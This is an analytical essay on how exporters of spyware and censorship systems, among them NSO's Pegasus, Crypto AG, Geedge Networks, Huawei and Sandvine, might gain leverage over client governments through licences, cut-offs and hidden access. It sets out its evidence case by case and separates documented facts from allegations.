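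Netanyahu had not known about the lapse until the call. He ordered the ministry to fix it, and that night an official rang NSO's operations room to have the Saudi systems switched back on. The compliance officer on duty refused to act without a signed licence. After hearing that the order came from Netanyahu, the officer agreed to accept an email from the ministry, and Pegasus was soon running again in Saudi Arabia. A courier brought the stamped licence to NSO's headquarters the next morning.

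In September 2020 Israel signed the first of the Abraham Accords, which established normal relations with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Commercial flights from Israel to the Gulf needed to cross Saudi Arabia, which opened its airspace to Israeli airliners for the first time. The Jerusalem Post adds that Netanyahu had renewed the licence hoping for the crown prince's "commitment and gratitude", and that the crown prince did not condemn the accords.

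### What rests on unnamed sources

The Times of Israel and The Jerusalem Post were both retelling the New York Times investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. The opening of the airspace and the signing of the accords are public facts, but the accounts of the telephone call, the crashing systems and the night-time exchange with the compliance officer come from people the New York Times did not name. It described its sources for the call as people familiar with the conversation. One of the Israelis involved said that only a small group of senior defence officials, reporting directly to Netanyahu, had dealt with the Saudis, under extreme secrecy. That would explain why no documents have surfaced, but it also makes the story hard to check.

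The details about the compliance officer suggest that somebody at NSO talked. If so, that person had a motive to show that the Israeli state decided who got Pegasus, because the United States had blacklisted the company two months before the article appeared in January 2022. This doesn't make the account false, and the account also reflects badly on NSO, since the company resumed service on the basis of an email.

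Netanyahu's office called it "a complete lie" that he had spoken to foreign leaders and offered them these systems in exchange for political or other gains. It said the defence ministry approved and supervised all such sales, as Israeli law requires. The denial does not rule out that the crown prince asked for the renewal and Netanyahu ordered it, without either of them mentioning anything in return.

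The reporting is also least definite about whether Israel traded the renewal for the airspace. The Times of Israel wrote that the crown prince got the renewal "in exchange for" opening the airspace, and The Jerusalem Post called the overflights part of the deal. But the passage that The Times of Israel quotes from the investigation gives only Netanyahu's motive, which was to keep the Saudis happy while he pursued a secret rapprochement with several Arab states. Nobody has produced an Israeli demand that linked the renewal to the airspace.

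Saudi Arabia also had bargaining power over Israel. Netanyahu wanted it to tolerate the accords, and the crown prince got him to overrule his own defence ministry within a day. One can reasonably read this as a client using its diplomatic value to get its spyware back. Israel did not let the licence lapse to gain access to Saudi airspace, since Netanyahu, who would have wanted that access, did not know the licence had lapsed.

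There is good but not conclusive evidence that the missing licence disabled the Saudi systems and that Netanyahu restored them at the crown prince's request. The renewal was plausibly connected to Saudi Arabia opening its airspace, because the timing fits and Netanyahu had a clear motive. But it is unproven that the kingdom would have kept its airspace closed without the renewal. It shared Israel's hostility to Iran and had its own reasons not to obstruct its Gulf neighbours.

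### Why a client cannot keep Pegasus running alone

Phone makers keep closing the flaws that Pegasus uses, so NSO's engineers search daily for new ones. Almost all of its researchers have worked in Israel's intelligence services. Boldend, an American company that built phone-hacking tools for US agencies, told the arms maker Raytheon in 2021 that it had found a way into WhatsApp but lost it after one WhatsApp update. A client that stopped receiving NSO's updates would lose access in much the same way, without NSO doing anything further.

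Pegasus also depends on computers outside the client's control. When the FBI tested it at a facility in New Jersey, the equipment there worked through a network of servers around the world. Amnesty International, having analysed NSO's internal documents, says that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers the spyware and relays its data, monitors customers' systems, and has to collaborate closely and continually with customers to keep Pegasus working. Starks (2026) reports Amnesty's account in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, along with NSO's long-standing position that only its clients operate the system. Amnesty and NSO disagree mainly about who operates the spyware and who can see what it collects. NSO can interrupt service either way, because the Saudi systems failed for lack of routine maintenance.

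A government can lose Pegasus because a phone maker has closed a flaw, because NSO has stopped running the servers, or because the ministry has not renewed the licence. The exporting state controls only this last cause, but if the licence lapses, NSO also cannot fix either of the other two problems. Almost three years after Huawei stopped maintaining the cameras in Lahore, two-thirds of them still worked. Without maintenance, Pegasus would probably have been of little use to the Saudis much sooner.

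### Limits that Israel built into the product

Israel can also restrict a client without cutting it off. Wary of angering Washington, it asked NSO to make Pegasus incapable of spying on American phone numbers. This is in effect an end-use condition built into the software, so a client cannot break it simply by ignoring its contract. The FBI ran into this limit as a customer. To test the ordinary version, its staff bought new phones and set them up with fictitious accounts and foreign SIM cards.

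NSO then offered the bureau a version called Phantom, which could reach any number in the United States. Commercially, Phantom differed from Pegasus largely because Israel had given it a special licence, which allowed sales only to American government agencies. Lawyers at the FBI and the justice department argued for two years about whether to use it. During that time the FBI renewed its contract for $5 million, and in 2021 it decided not to deploy Phantom.

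The block protected Israel's relationship with Washington better than it protected Americans. It worked by phone number, which is a poor guide to who owns a phone. Robinson notes that somebody used Pegasus to hack the phones of a dozen American diplomats who had foreign numbers while working abroad.

Israel reportedly applied the same reasoning to Russian phones when Estonia tried to buy Pegasus. It first approved the sale, and Estonia paid $30 million towards the system. A senior Russian official then told Israeli security agencies that Moscow knew about the purchase. The defence ministry decided that Estonia could not use Pegasus against Russian numbers, and the sale did not go through. Israel used its control over the licence to put Russia's wishes over Estonia's, but it asked Estonia for nothing in return, so this was not leverage over a client.

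### Pegasus and the Abraham Accords

The larger claim is that Pegasus helped bring Arab governments to make peace with Israel. Bergman and Mazzetti write that the sales were fundamental to winning Arab support for Israel's campaign against Iran and to securing the accords. Israel offered Pegasus to the United Arab Emirates in 2013, seven years before the signing, and the Emirati government used it against domestic critics such as the activist Ahmed Mansoor. Robinson writes that nearly every signatory received the spyware. According to *On Pegasus* in the London Review of Books, some signatories began to target their domestic opponents with it only days after Netanyahu visited.

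These facts fit the idea that Israel used Pegasus as a gift to build trust with governments it could not yet recognise openly. They fit nearly as well with a simpler explanation, that the rapprochement led to the sales. Israel and the Gulf monarchies had a common enemy in Iran and reasons to cooperate on intelligence, and a country planning to normalise relations would naturally be a candidate for an export licence. The same investigation links Pegasus sales to United Nations votes more favourable to Israel by Mexico and Panama, but testing that claim requires voting data.

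Saudi Arabia does not fit the strong version of the claim well. The crown prince depended on Pegasus enough to phone a foreign prime minister about it, yet his kingdom did not sign the Abraham Accords in 2020. It allowed overflights and withheld criticism, which were much smaller steps than recognising Israel. By the cut-off test, losing Pegasus might have hurt the kingdom more than allowing overflights did, but plainly not enough to make it recognise Israel.

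The Emirates' case fits a promise better than a threat. Offering a powerful tool years before any treaty can improve relations even if the exporter never mentions withdrawing it. By the definition used here, the offer counts as leverage only if the Emirates would otherwise have stayed out of the accords, and no one has shown that.

### NSO's dependence on the United States

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted NSO's own suppliers by adding the company to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) explains that NSO was listed because it had supplied spyware that foreign governments used to target officials, journalists, activists, academics and embassy workers. The licence requirement covers every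 item under US export rules, without exceptions, and officials presume that they will refuse applications.

NSO used Dell computers and Amazon's cloud servers, and Bergman and Mazzetti wrote that it might be unable to function without American technology. Israeli officials reacted as if Washington had attacked the state. They argued that if NSO collapsed, Russia and China might fill the gap. NSO's executives resented the listing because the United States had been a customer. The FBI had paid to test Pegasus, and the CIA had paid for Djibouti's government to acquire it in 2018.

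Israel could shut off the crown prince's spyware but could not protect NSO, the company that made it. Creditors described NSO as insolvent in December 2021, and in 2022 it cut about 100 of its 750 jobs. But it did not close, which suggests that it still had some way to get what it needed despite a near-total American ban. Debts and lawsuits also hurt NSO, so the listing does not explain its whole decline.

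NSO has spent heavily to get off the list, but neither its lobbying nor the Israeli government's help has worked. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, counted at least $7.6 million in lobbying fees between 2020 and 2024 and a further $190,000 or more in 2025. The company tried to have its case raised when President Biden met Israel's prime minister, Yair Lapid, in July 2022. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, its lawyers urgently sought a meeting with the secretary of state. More recently, Netanyahu's office approached Washington directly on its behalf.

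NSO next turned to American ownership. A Luxembourg company owned by NSO co-founder Omri Lavie had held the shares since March 2023, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. In October 2025 a group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought control for tens of millions of dollars, compared with a valuation of about $1 billion in a 2019 buyout. David Friedman, the American ambassador to Israel during Donald Trump's first term, became chairman in November and promised to use his ties to the administration to rebuild the business. Panagiotopoulos suggests that an American corporate structure might make the listing redundant, because the Entity List applies only to foreign companies.

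Israel kept control over NSO's exports after American investors bought the company. The sale needed approval from the Israeli defence ministry's export control agency. In heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*, a company spokesman said that the headquarters and main operations would stay in Israel, under the ministry's full supervision. A government buying Pegasus in 2026 therefore still needs Israel's permission, while the seller remains subject to American restrictions. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (June 2026) still described NSO as blacklisted by the US government.

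An American court added another restriction in 2025, when federal judge Phyllis Hamilton barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO had said that such an order could put it out of business, according to Law in Action. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, accused NSO in June 2026 of breaking the order. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton ruled in October that the evidence was not clear and convincing enough for a contempt finding. WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detected the activity, because revealing them could help spyware companies hide. The ruling shows how hard it is to prove a breach, but the injunction still stands, so a court in California can reduce the value to NSO's clients of a system that Israel has licensed.

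### Applying the cut-off test

The test compares the client's loss from a cut-off (v × T + K) with its loss from meeting the demand. The original installation fee gives a rough figure for K, about $55 million. That is a small sum for Saudi Arabia, so most of the pressure must have come from v × T, the value of the spyware over the months it would take to replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the palace valued Pegasus at $10 million a month and needed a year to find something as good. It would then lose $175 million from a cut-off (10 × 12 + 55).

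Letting Israeli airliners fly overhead cost the kingdom almost no money, but it was politically harmful because Saudi Arabia had never allowed it before and did not recognise Israel. Giving way made sense if the crown prince considered that harm worth less than $175 million. Recognising Israel would have harmed him far more, and he did not do it.

Saudi Arabia did not have to judge whether Israel would carry out a threat, as a client normally would, because the systems were already failing. Netanyahu's promise to restore them was easy to believe because he could keep it overnight at almost no expense. The arrangement was also easy to enforce, since Israel could let the next licence lapse and Saudi Arabia could close its airspace again.

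Lahore, where a cut-off won Huawei nothing, makes a useful comparison.

| | Huawei's cameras in Lahore | Pegasus in Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Why service stopped | The province had not paid | Israel did not renew the licence |
| Who felt the loss | Provincial police | The crown prince and his security services |
| Who could restore it | Huawei, with new equipment | Israel's prime minister, with an order |
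| Time from agreement to restored service | More than six months | One night |
| What followed | Huawei dropped its demands | Israeli airliners crossed Saudi airspace |

The biggest difference is that the man who wanted the spyware in Saudi Arabia also decided who could use the airspace, while Punjab's police, who felt the loss, did not control the money. Secrecy also helped, because neither leader had to defend the bargain, if there was one, to a parliament or the public. Few safe city contracts combine these conditions with a product that fails quickly, a state that controls its renewal, and a favour the client can easily grant.

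How much longer Israel could count on that position depends on its competitors. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 entities in 42 countries connected to the spyware market. Far fewer vendors can match Pegasus, so the count is of little use for estimating how long a customer would need to replace it. Saudi Arabia became a customer of QuaDream, an Israeli company whose founders included former NSO employees, but buying another Israeli product may not have freed the kingdom from Israeli licensing. QuaDream appears to have closed in 2023. Intellexa, whose Predator spyware competes with Pegasus, has since joined NSO on the American Entity List.

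## What can a supplier see inside the systems it sells?

Public evidence does not settle whether NSO's staff can read the data Pegasus collects. Outsiders know more about its competitor, Intellexa, because one of Intellexa's training videos leaked. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) describes the video, which the company made for its support staff in mid-2023. An instructor uses TeamViewer, an ordinary remote-access program, to connect to a Predator system on a customer's premises. When a colleague asks whether this is a test system, the instructor answers that it is a live "customer environment". The TeamViewer window lists at least ten customers under code names such as Eagle and Phoenix.

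In the video, an Intellexa employee browses the customer's logs for half an hour. The logs record an apparently failed attempt to infect a phone in Kazakhstan, including the target's internet address and the phone's software versions. Amnesty, which checked leaked files for the media organisations behind the story, thinks Intellexa's staff might also be able to reach the dashboard where the customer views stolen messages. It saw no sign in the video that the customer had approved the connection. A lawyer for Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, replied that Dilian had not operated any cyber system, but did not answer the specific findings.

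Access like this makes the panopticon effect possible. Claims of such access come from leakers, business rivals, journalists and embarrassed customers, and they vary widely in quality. Some are backed by internal records or an official inquiry, some are allegations by officials or other insiders who publish no proof, and some are an analyst's inferences from what the equipment could do. Intellexa's access is documented, and the documentation is better still for a much larger operation that the CIA and West German intelligence ran through a Swiss manufacturer.

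### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based in the Swiss town of Zug, sold cipher machines under what Swissinfo calls the guise of Swiss neutrality. According to an AFP report carried by SecurityWeek, it sold them to some 120 countries between the Second World War and the early 2000s, including Iran, India, Pakistan and countries in South America. These customers did not know that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, had bought the company in 1970. The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed the purchase in February 2020, drawing on a classified internal CIA history.

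The new owners weakened the product. A cipher machine scrambles a message using a secret key that the customer chooses, and an eavesdropper without the key should face too many combinations to try. But a designer can make the scrambling follow a hidden pattern, which leaves few enough combinations for a computer to search. The customer sees only scrambled text and cannot tell the difference. According to Swissinfo's *Investigation opened into Swiss encryption firm linked to CIA*, Crypto AG had a secure type of machine and a modified type that the two agencies could break. Switzerland was one of the few countries to receive the secure type.

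This kind of access needed no connection to the customer's machine. Listening posts intercepted the encrypted messages in transit, and the agencies used their knowledge of the design to decrypt them. A foreign ministry could keep every foreign engineer out of its cipher room and store all its data at home, and the agencies could still read its messages. Data protections like Malta's do not protect against a flaw in the design.

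In the 1980s, roughly 40 per cent of the foreign communications that American code-breakers processed came from Crypto AG's machines, according to AFP text reproduced by CIMPLE (2020), a database of news articles. The machines gave the CIA and Germany's BND valuable information during the hostage crisis at the US embassy in Tehran, which began in 1979, and the Falklands War of 1982. The Washington Post reported that the United States passed intelligence about Argentina's forces to Britain during that war. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*, so the agencies could not use them to spy on their main adversaries. The BND left the venture in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

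After the revelations, the Swiss parliament's oversight committee for the intelligence services, GPDel (2021), found that Swiss foreign intelligence had learned of the secret owners by 1993, used the knowledge to decrypt foreign messages itself, and failed to inform the responsible minister. In 2019 the service was still playing down the relevance of the case. In its formal reply, the Swiss government, the Federal Council (2021), described an intelligence operation that began in the 1970s, when the company came under the joint ownership of foreign services. The evidence of access is unusually strong for a covert operation because it includes both the owner's own history and a government's written acknowledgement.

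### Geedge Networks

Geedge Networks has sold governments a version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, since its founding in 2018. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall. Its main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, is installed at telecoms companies and can inspect or block nearly all of a country's internet traffic. More than 100,000 of Geedge's internal documents leaked in 2024. Researchers and reporters spent most of a year reading them before a hacktivist group published the whole collection on 11 September 2025.

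InterSecLab, a digital security laboratory that led much of this work, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country. The files identify the fifth country only as A24, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship technology*. Geedge took over from Sandvine in Pakistan.

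Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* summarises InterSecLab's most important findings, which concern what happens after installation. The system relies on Geedge's employees in China to manage it remotely. Geedge also shares data about its clients' internet users with students at Mesalab, a research laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body.

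Geedge manages its system in Myanmar remotely but does not decide what people there may read. *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) explains that local staff use an application to choose which virtual private networks to allow or block, while Geedge updates the underlying inspection software from China. The campaign group Justice For Myanmar describes a similar division of labour in an account summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The gateway runs in 26 data centres under the central control of the junta's National Cyber Security Center, and Geedge provides engineers, training and long-term support. The International Republican Institute found that China gives priority to the client's absolute control, but this is only partly true of Geedge, because its staff can see inside the system even though the client controls the rules.

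*Geedge Cases* (2026), a technical study by Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, supports the finding about Mesalab. The researchers searched the leaked files, including text in screenshots and old versions of the code, for website addresses. They found 6.9 million addresses that were in use and tested each one 25 times from inside China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria to see which the censors blocked. Then they traced the blocked addresses back to the files that contained them.

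The two files with the most blocked addresses, 57,362 and 36,467, were in Mesalab's code repositories. Both are labeled E21, which InterSecLab had identified as Geedge's code name for Ethiopia. The files list server names, the part of an encrypted connection that reveals which site the user is visiting. Sheffey and colleagues concluded that the names appeared to come from taps on a network and did not come from published rankings of popular sites.

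A laboratory in China seems to have obtained the names of websites that people in Ethiopia were visiting. Such a list is useful for research on censorship but reveals little about any individual. It does not show whether the laboratory also received records of who had visited each site. Sheffey and colleagues found few of the clients' own blocking rules in the leak, and think this is because Geedge treated those rules as customer data.

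The leaked files are almost certainly genuine. Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, built and ran a copy of the gateway from the leaked code. Peculiarities in the software, including custom random number generators, let them recognise it in the Great Firewall. The gateway is one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems, according to Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*.

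Geedge is nominally a private company, but it is hard to separate from the laboratory. Wu notes in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that Geedge's chief technology officer came from Mesalab and that many of the laboratory's teachers and students contributed to the company's code. But Tong and Cai found no explicit instructions from the Chinese state in the leak. The flow of data to a state laboratory is documented, but any use of that data by Chinese intelligence is inferred. Proton VPN's *Government surveillance boosted by sale of China's surveillance systems* infers that the Communist Party must at least know about Geedge's exports, because the Party oversees the Academy. That inference is reasonable, though Proton sells tools for getting around such filters and benefits from alarm about them.

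### The African Union headquarters

China gave the African Union its headquarters in Addis Ababa, a building worth about $200 million, which opened in 2012 with Chinese-installed computer systems. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's servers had copied data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years, and had been busiest between midnight and two in the morning, when the offices were almost empty. Technicians noticed this in January 2017. The African Union then bought its own servers, declined a Chinese offer to configure them, and searched the building, finding microphones in desks and walls.

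Le Monde relied on unnamed sources inside the African Union. China's ambassador to the organisation dismissed the story as ridiculous. Moussa Faki Mahamat, the head of the organisation's executive commission, said on a visit to Beijing that the allegations were false. Huawei, which had supplied much of the network equipment, later said that any leak had not come from its technology.

Nobody has published the server logs that would show whether the transfers happened. The denials are weak evidence, because Beijing would deny spying whether or not it had done so, and the African Union depended on Chinese money for much besides its building. Several insiders gave consistent details that colleagues could easily have contradicted, and the reported replacement of the servers is what one would expect if the insiders were right. The transfers probably happened, but they remain an allegation by unnamed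 officials.

In December 2020 Reuters reported a later incident, citing an internal memo, in which suspected Chinese hackers had been copying footage from the headquarters' security cameras. China denied it. Even proof that Chinese agents took the footage would not prove that they used a supplier's access, because hackers can also break into networks built by another country's companies.

### Lahore

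In 2019 the BBC's *Panorama* programme reported that Huawei had fitted cards with Wi-Fi transmitters inside the cabinets that served Lahore's police cameras. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority had found the cards in 2017 and asked Huawei to remove them because of the potential for misuse, and Huawei complied. The company called this a misunderstanding. It said the cards were there to provide diagnostic information and that its bidding documents had mentioned them.

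Both sides agree that the cabinets contained Wi-Fi cards, but the cards' purpose is less clear. Technicians could use them to check a cabinet from the street without opening it, but so could a spy, or anyone else who got close enough and broke the security. No evidence has emerged that anyone used the cards to spy or break in.

In August 2021, Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), a small American contractor that had written software for the Lahore project, sued Huawei in a federal court in California. It accused Huawei of stealing trade secrets and of using BES's software as a back door to extract data important to Pakistan's national security. According to Daily Sabah, BES said Huawei had made it install a copy of the system in a laboratory in China, "not merely for testing purposes but with full access to data". BES said it agreed after Huawei threatened to end its contract and withhold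 payment, and told it that the Pakistani government had approved.

Huawei replied that there was no evidence it had ever put a back door in its products. In Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan*, the company acknowledged setting up a separate version of the Lahore system in China but said it was a test version, physically isolated from the customer's live network, so Huawei could not have extracted data through it. It also pointed out that Huawei and BES were already suing each other in Pakistan and that BES had stopped operating and had no revenue.

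The dispute is therefore about whether live police data ever reached the copy in China. Network records could show this, but the claim comes from a litigant seeking money, so it is weaker evidence than a statement by a disinterested official. The authority had the best opportunity to check. ProPakistani reported that its chief operating officer, Kamran Khan, said it was examining the accusations, had asked Huawei for an explanation and had put a data security check on the company. Neither the authority nor the court has since published a finding that Huawei took the data. The authority took Huawei back the next year, so it evidently did not see the allegation as a reason to change suppliers.

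Even by BES's account, the threats in Lahore were aimed at a subcontractor. Pakistan, the client, had supposedly been told that everything was in order, or had agreed to it.

### What the access was worth

| Case | Evidence of access | Known benefit to the supplier or its state | Known demand on a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Documents and an official inquiry | Diplomatic and military intelligence | None |
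| Intellexa | Leaked video and company records | Technical support, staff training | None |
| Geedge | Leaked files and code | Research data, better filters | None |
| African Union | Unnamed officials, contradicted by named ones | Unknown | None |
| Lahore | Copy in China admitted; access to live data alleged by a litigant | Unknown | None |

The last column contains no demands even for Crypto AG, which has the fullest public record and whose operation lasted almost half a century. The intelligence still harmed clients. Argentina lost some of its military secrets to Britain, its enemy in the Falklands War, without being asked for anything. This was spying rather than leverage, because Argentina did not change its behaviour to satisfy the United States.

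But spying can make other forms of pressure more effective, because a negotiator who knows how much the other side will concede can ask for exactly that much. The Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency monitored Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo during the 1978 Camp David peace talks.

The cut-off test gives a rough idea of what such knowledge is worth. In the earlier example, a cut-off would cost a client $156 million if replacement were slow and $84 million if it were quick. Suppose the exporting state thinks the two cases are equally likely, and that a concession is worth as much to the state as it costs the client. A demand costing just under $84 million would succeed in either case. A demand costing just under $156 million would succeed only half the time, for an average gain of about $78 million, so the smaller demand is better.

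If the exporter can read its clients' own estimates, it can ask each client for nearly its limit and gain $120 million on average. Access is then worth about $36 million, but only because the exporter could already credibly threaten to cut the client off. The exporter also needs access to the right information. Beijing could not learn from lists of websites visited in Ethiopia how long the Ethiopian government would take to replace its filter.

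Geedge's access has a different commercial value because it lets the company pool information from all its installations. Geedge uses this information to keep a shared database of the servers that virtual private networks and similar tools use. Tong and Cai report that once a server is identified in one country, Geedge's clients elsewhere can add it to their block lists almost immediately. Each client gives up some information about its network in return for a better filter. A government that understood this exchange might well accept it.

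The arrangement also makes Geedge harder to replace. A rival could copy the hardware, but its filter would miss servers that Geedge's other clients had already found, and a client that switched would notice the difference for some time. This lengthens the replacement time in the test. It is probably the most plausible way for access to create leverage, since it does not depend on anyone keeping a secret or making a threat.

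Geedge could also threaten to let a government's licence lapse, because it limits how long its software runs. Global Voices reports that it set these limits with a licensing tool from a subsidiary of the French company Thales. Thales replied that Geedge's software does not need the tool to function. There is no public record of Geedge letting a licence lapse to punish a government.

### Why hidden access makes a poor threat

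A state has to reveal its hidden access to use it as a threat. For example, it might tell a foreign minister that it has read the ministry's cables and will publish them unless the minister's government votes a certain way. The minister then knows that the machines are unsafe and will replace them or stop using them for anything important, so the state will lose access to future cables even if it gets the vote.

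The cost of the threat depends on how many other clients find out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cipher company has 100 client governments, that reading each one's messages is worth $1 million a month, and that the machines will stay in use for ten more years. If only the threatened client replaces its machines, the supplier loses $120 million, and the concession has to be worth more than that to justify the threat. If there is also a one in ten chance that the story spreads and half of the other 99 clients leave, the expected loss rises by $594 million, to $714 million. Few concessions from a small state would be worth that much.

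Crypto AG's owners nearly revealed that they could read customers' messages, even though they had not used that access to threaten anyone. In April 1986 President Ronald Reagan justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, sent between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. According to the Washington Post, this made it clear that the United States could read Libya's communications, and Iran, which used the same company's machines, grew suspicious. In 1992 Iran detained a Crypto AG salesman for several months. According to DW, the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service and one of the company's owners, allegedly paid $1 million for his release, and the affair was one of the reasons it left the operation a year later.

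The salesman later spoke publicly about his suspicions. Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia cancelled or suspended contracts, according to the CIA history reported by the Washington Post. Yet Iran, which had the strongest reason to stop buying, resumed almost immediately. The African Union signed a cooperation agreement with Huawei in 2019, the year after Le Monde's report, and Lahore also resumed working with Huawei.

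These clients may have judged that a replacement would be expensive or no safer, or they may not have believed the stories. Suppliers seem to lose fewer customers over press reports of access than was assumed in the arithmetic. An open threat would be harder for clients to ignore. A government that wants to keep its equipment can accept a supplier's denial of a press report, as the African Union did in public, but not after the supplier's own state has told it that the access is real.

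Two kinds of access would still be useful to a supplier after it had used them as a threat. The first is access the client already knows about, such as a remote connection for repairs. Intellexa's customers presumably knew that its engineers gave them technical support, even if they did not approve each connection, so reminding them of it would reveal little. A careful client would still keep its most sensitive material off the system, though. The second is material the supplier has already copied, which stays embarrassing after the client changes its equipment. Intellexa's logs could show whom a government tried to spy on. Publishing them would embarrass that government, but would also show every other customer that Intellexa keeps such records and is willing to release them.

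## What happens after a supplier cuts a client off?

A threat of cut-off works only if the client would suffer while it looked for a substitute. Since 2014 several suppliers have left clients over misuse, sanctions or bad publicity, and those clients' experience gives real replacement times to compare with the hypothetical ones in the cut-off test. Most of these suppliers wanted to leave and made no demands, so the cases are little help in judging whether governments yield to demands. They are good evidence of how much a government loses when service ends.

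### Pakistan's firewall

Pakistan's national firewall, the Web Monitoring System, ran on Sandvine's technology from 2018. According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), Sandvine had shipped equipment to at least three Pakistani companies with a history of government work. Sandvine left the country in 2023, and Geedge replaced it that year. Global Voices attributes the departure to American sanctions, but the United States did not add Sandvine to its Entity List until February 2024. The Globe and Mail reported that the company left amid growing scrutiny of its work there. That explanation fits the dates better, though Sandvine may well have anticipated the sanctions.

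Nobody has reported a period when Pakistan's firewall was down. A leaked status document dated 8 December 2023, cited in Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), lists the new system at a gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges and a cable landing station. Geedge's engineers were already fixing a fault at a Pakistani site in July 2023, according to Lantern's *Pakistan*, an index of the leaked files.

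According to a summary in Lantern, Geedge's own timelines date its first "South Asian" project to 2021 (one gives May, another August). If that project was in Pakistan, which is an inference in the index, the Pakistani government had chosen Sandvine's successor about two years before Sandvine left. Software wrote Lantern's summaries, so this evidence needs some caution.

Geedge also reused equipment from earlier suppliers. Early versions of its system ran on Sandvine hardware, and it kept the devices from Niagara Networks, an American company, that copy traffic off the fibre cables. A Hamson, one of the Pakistani firms that had received Sandvine's shipments, helped to install and maintain the new system. AppLogic Networks, as Sandvine now calls itself, said it was not aware of Geedge and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment with no special capability. That is probably true,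 and it explains why the hardware was so easy to reuse. Niagara told Reuters that it does not know who ends up using its products, according to The New Arab's *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says*, and a supplier in that position cannot cut off a client for misuse.

The price is uncertain because Pakistan held no public tender. Press reports cited by Amnesty International suggested that the government redirected an initial five billion rupees, about $17.9 million, to a digital infrastructure programme in November 2023.

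Pakistan ended up with a more powerful firewall. Its operators can see which phone and SIM card visited which site, block virtual private networks, and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. In 2024 the campaign group Access Now counted 21 internet shutdowns in the country, and the telecoms regulator acknowledged more than 100,000 instances of blocked content. These totals cover everything the authorities did, and a government can shut down the internet without a sophisticated filter, so they don't measure what Geedge added.

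The new firewall brought new foreign suppliers, who might in principle cut Pakistan off as well. But according to a leaked note indexed by Lantern (2026), a software licence at the Pakistani site expired on 21 October 2023 and the system kept authenticating itself and providing service. This lends some support to Thales's denial that Geedge depends on its licensing tool. If the system keeps running after a licence expires, the threat of letting one expire would give Thales or Geedge little leverage.

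### Belarus and Sandvine's other withdrawals

Sandvine had already left Belarus in 2020. Gallagher reported for Bloomberg that a state internet agency there had used its equipment to block social media, messaging apps and foreign news sites for several days in August, during protests against Alexander Lukashenko's disputed re-election. Sandvine's executives at first defended the contract to their staff, with the chief technology officer saying, "We don't want to play world police." A week or so later the company announced that someone had inserted "custom code" into its products to restrict information during the election. It said this breached a licence term against human rights violations, which automatically ended the agreement.

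Sandvine stopped providing software updates and technical help, but its spokesman acknowledged that the equipment would remain usable in the short term. Belarus could therefore keep filtering while it looked for another vendor. There is no public account of what, if anything, it bought. The licence term did not prevent the blocking in August, and the company enforced it only after journalists, a US senator and some of its own employees complained.

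Being added to the US Entity List, which already included NSO, forced Sandvine into a much larger withdrawal. The US removed the company from the list in October 2024, eight months after adding it. By then Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). Sandvine (2024) announced that it would sell only in democracies.

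The United States had clear leverage over Sandvine, a foreign supplier, and got it to give up business in 56 countries, which it probably would not have done otherwise. Little is known about what happened to censorship in those countries afterward. Pakistan is the only documented case of a country replacing Sandvine with Geedge, since Geedge's other known foreign clients were buying something they had not had before. Some of the remaining countries may have found other vendors, and some may have kept using equipment that nobody updates.

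### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in a memo, published as *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The services included cloud storage and AI tools. He added that Microsoft, as a company and not a government, decided for itself what to offer its customers.

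The unit had apparently moved the recordings by that date. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* relays the Guardian's report that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch servers soon after the first article, reportedly to Amazon Web Services. The Guardian's intelligence sources said only that the unit planned to use Amazon, according to an extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered questions about this. The evidence that the data left Microsoft is therefore stronger than the evidence that it went to Amazon, but both claims rest on unnamed sources.

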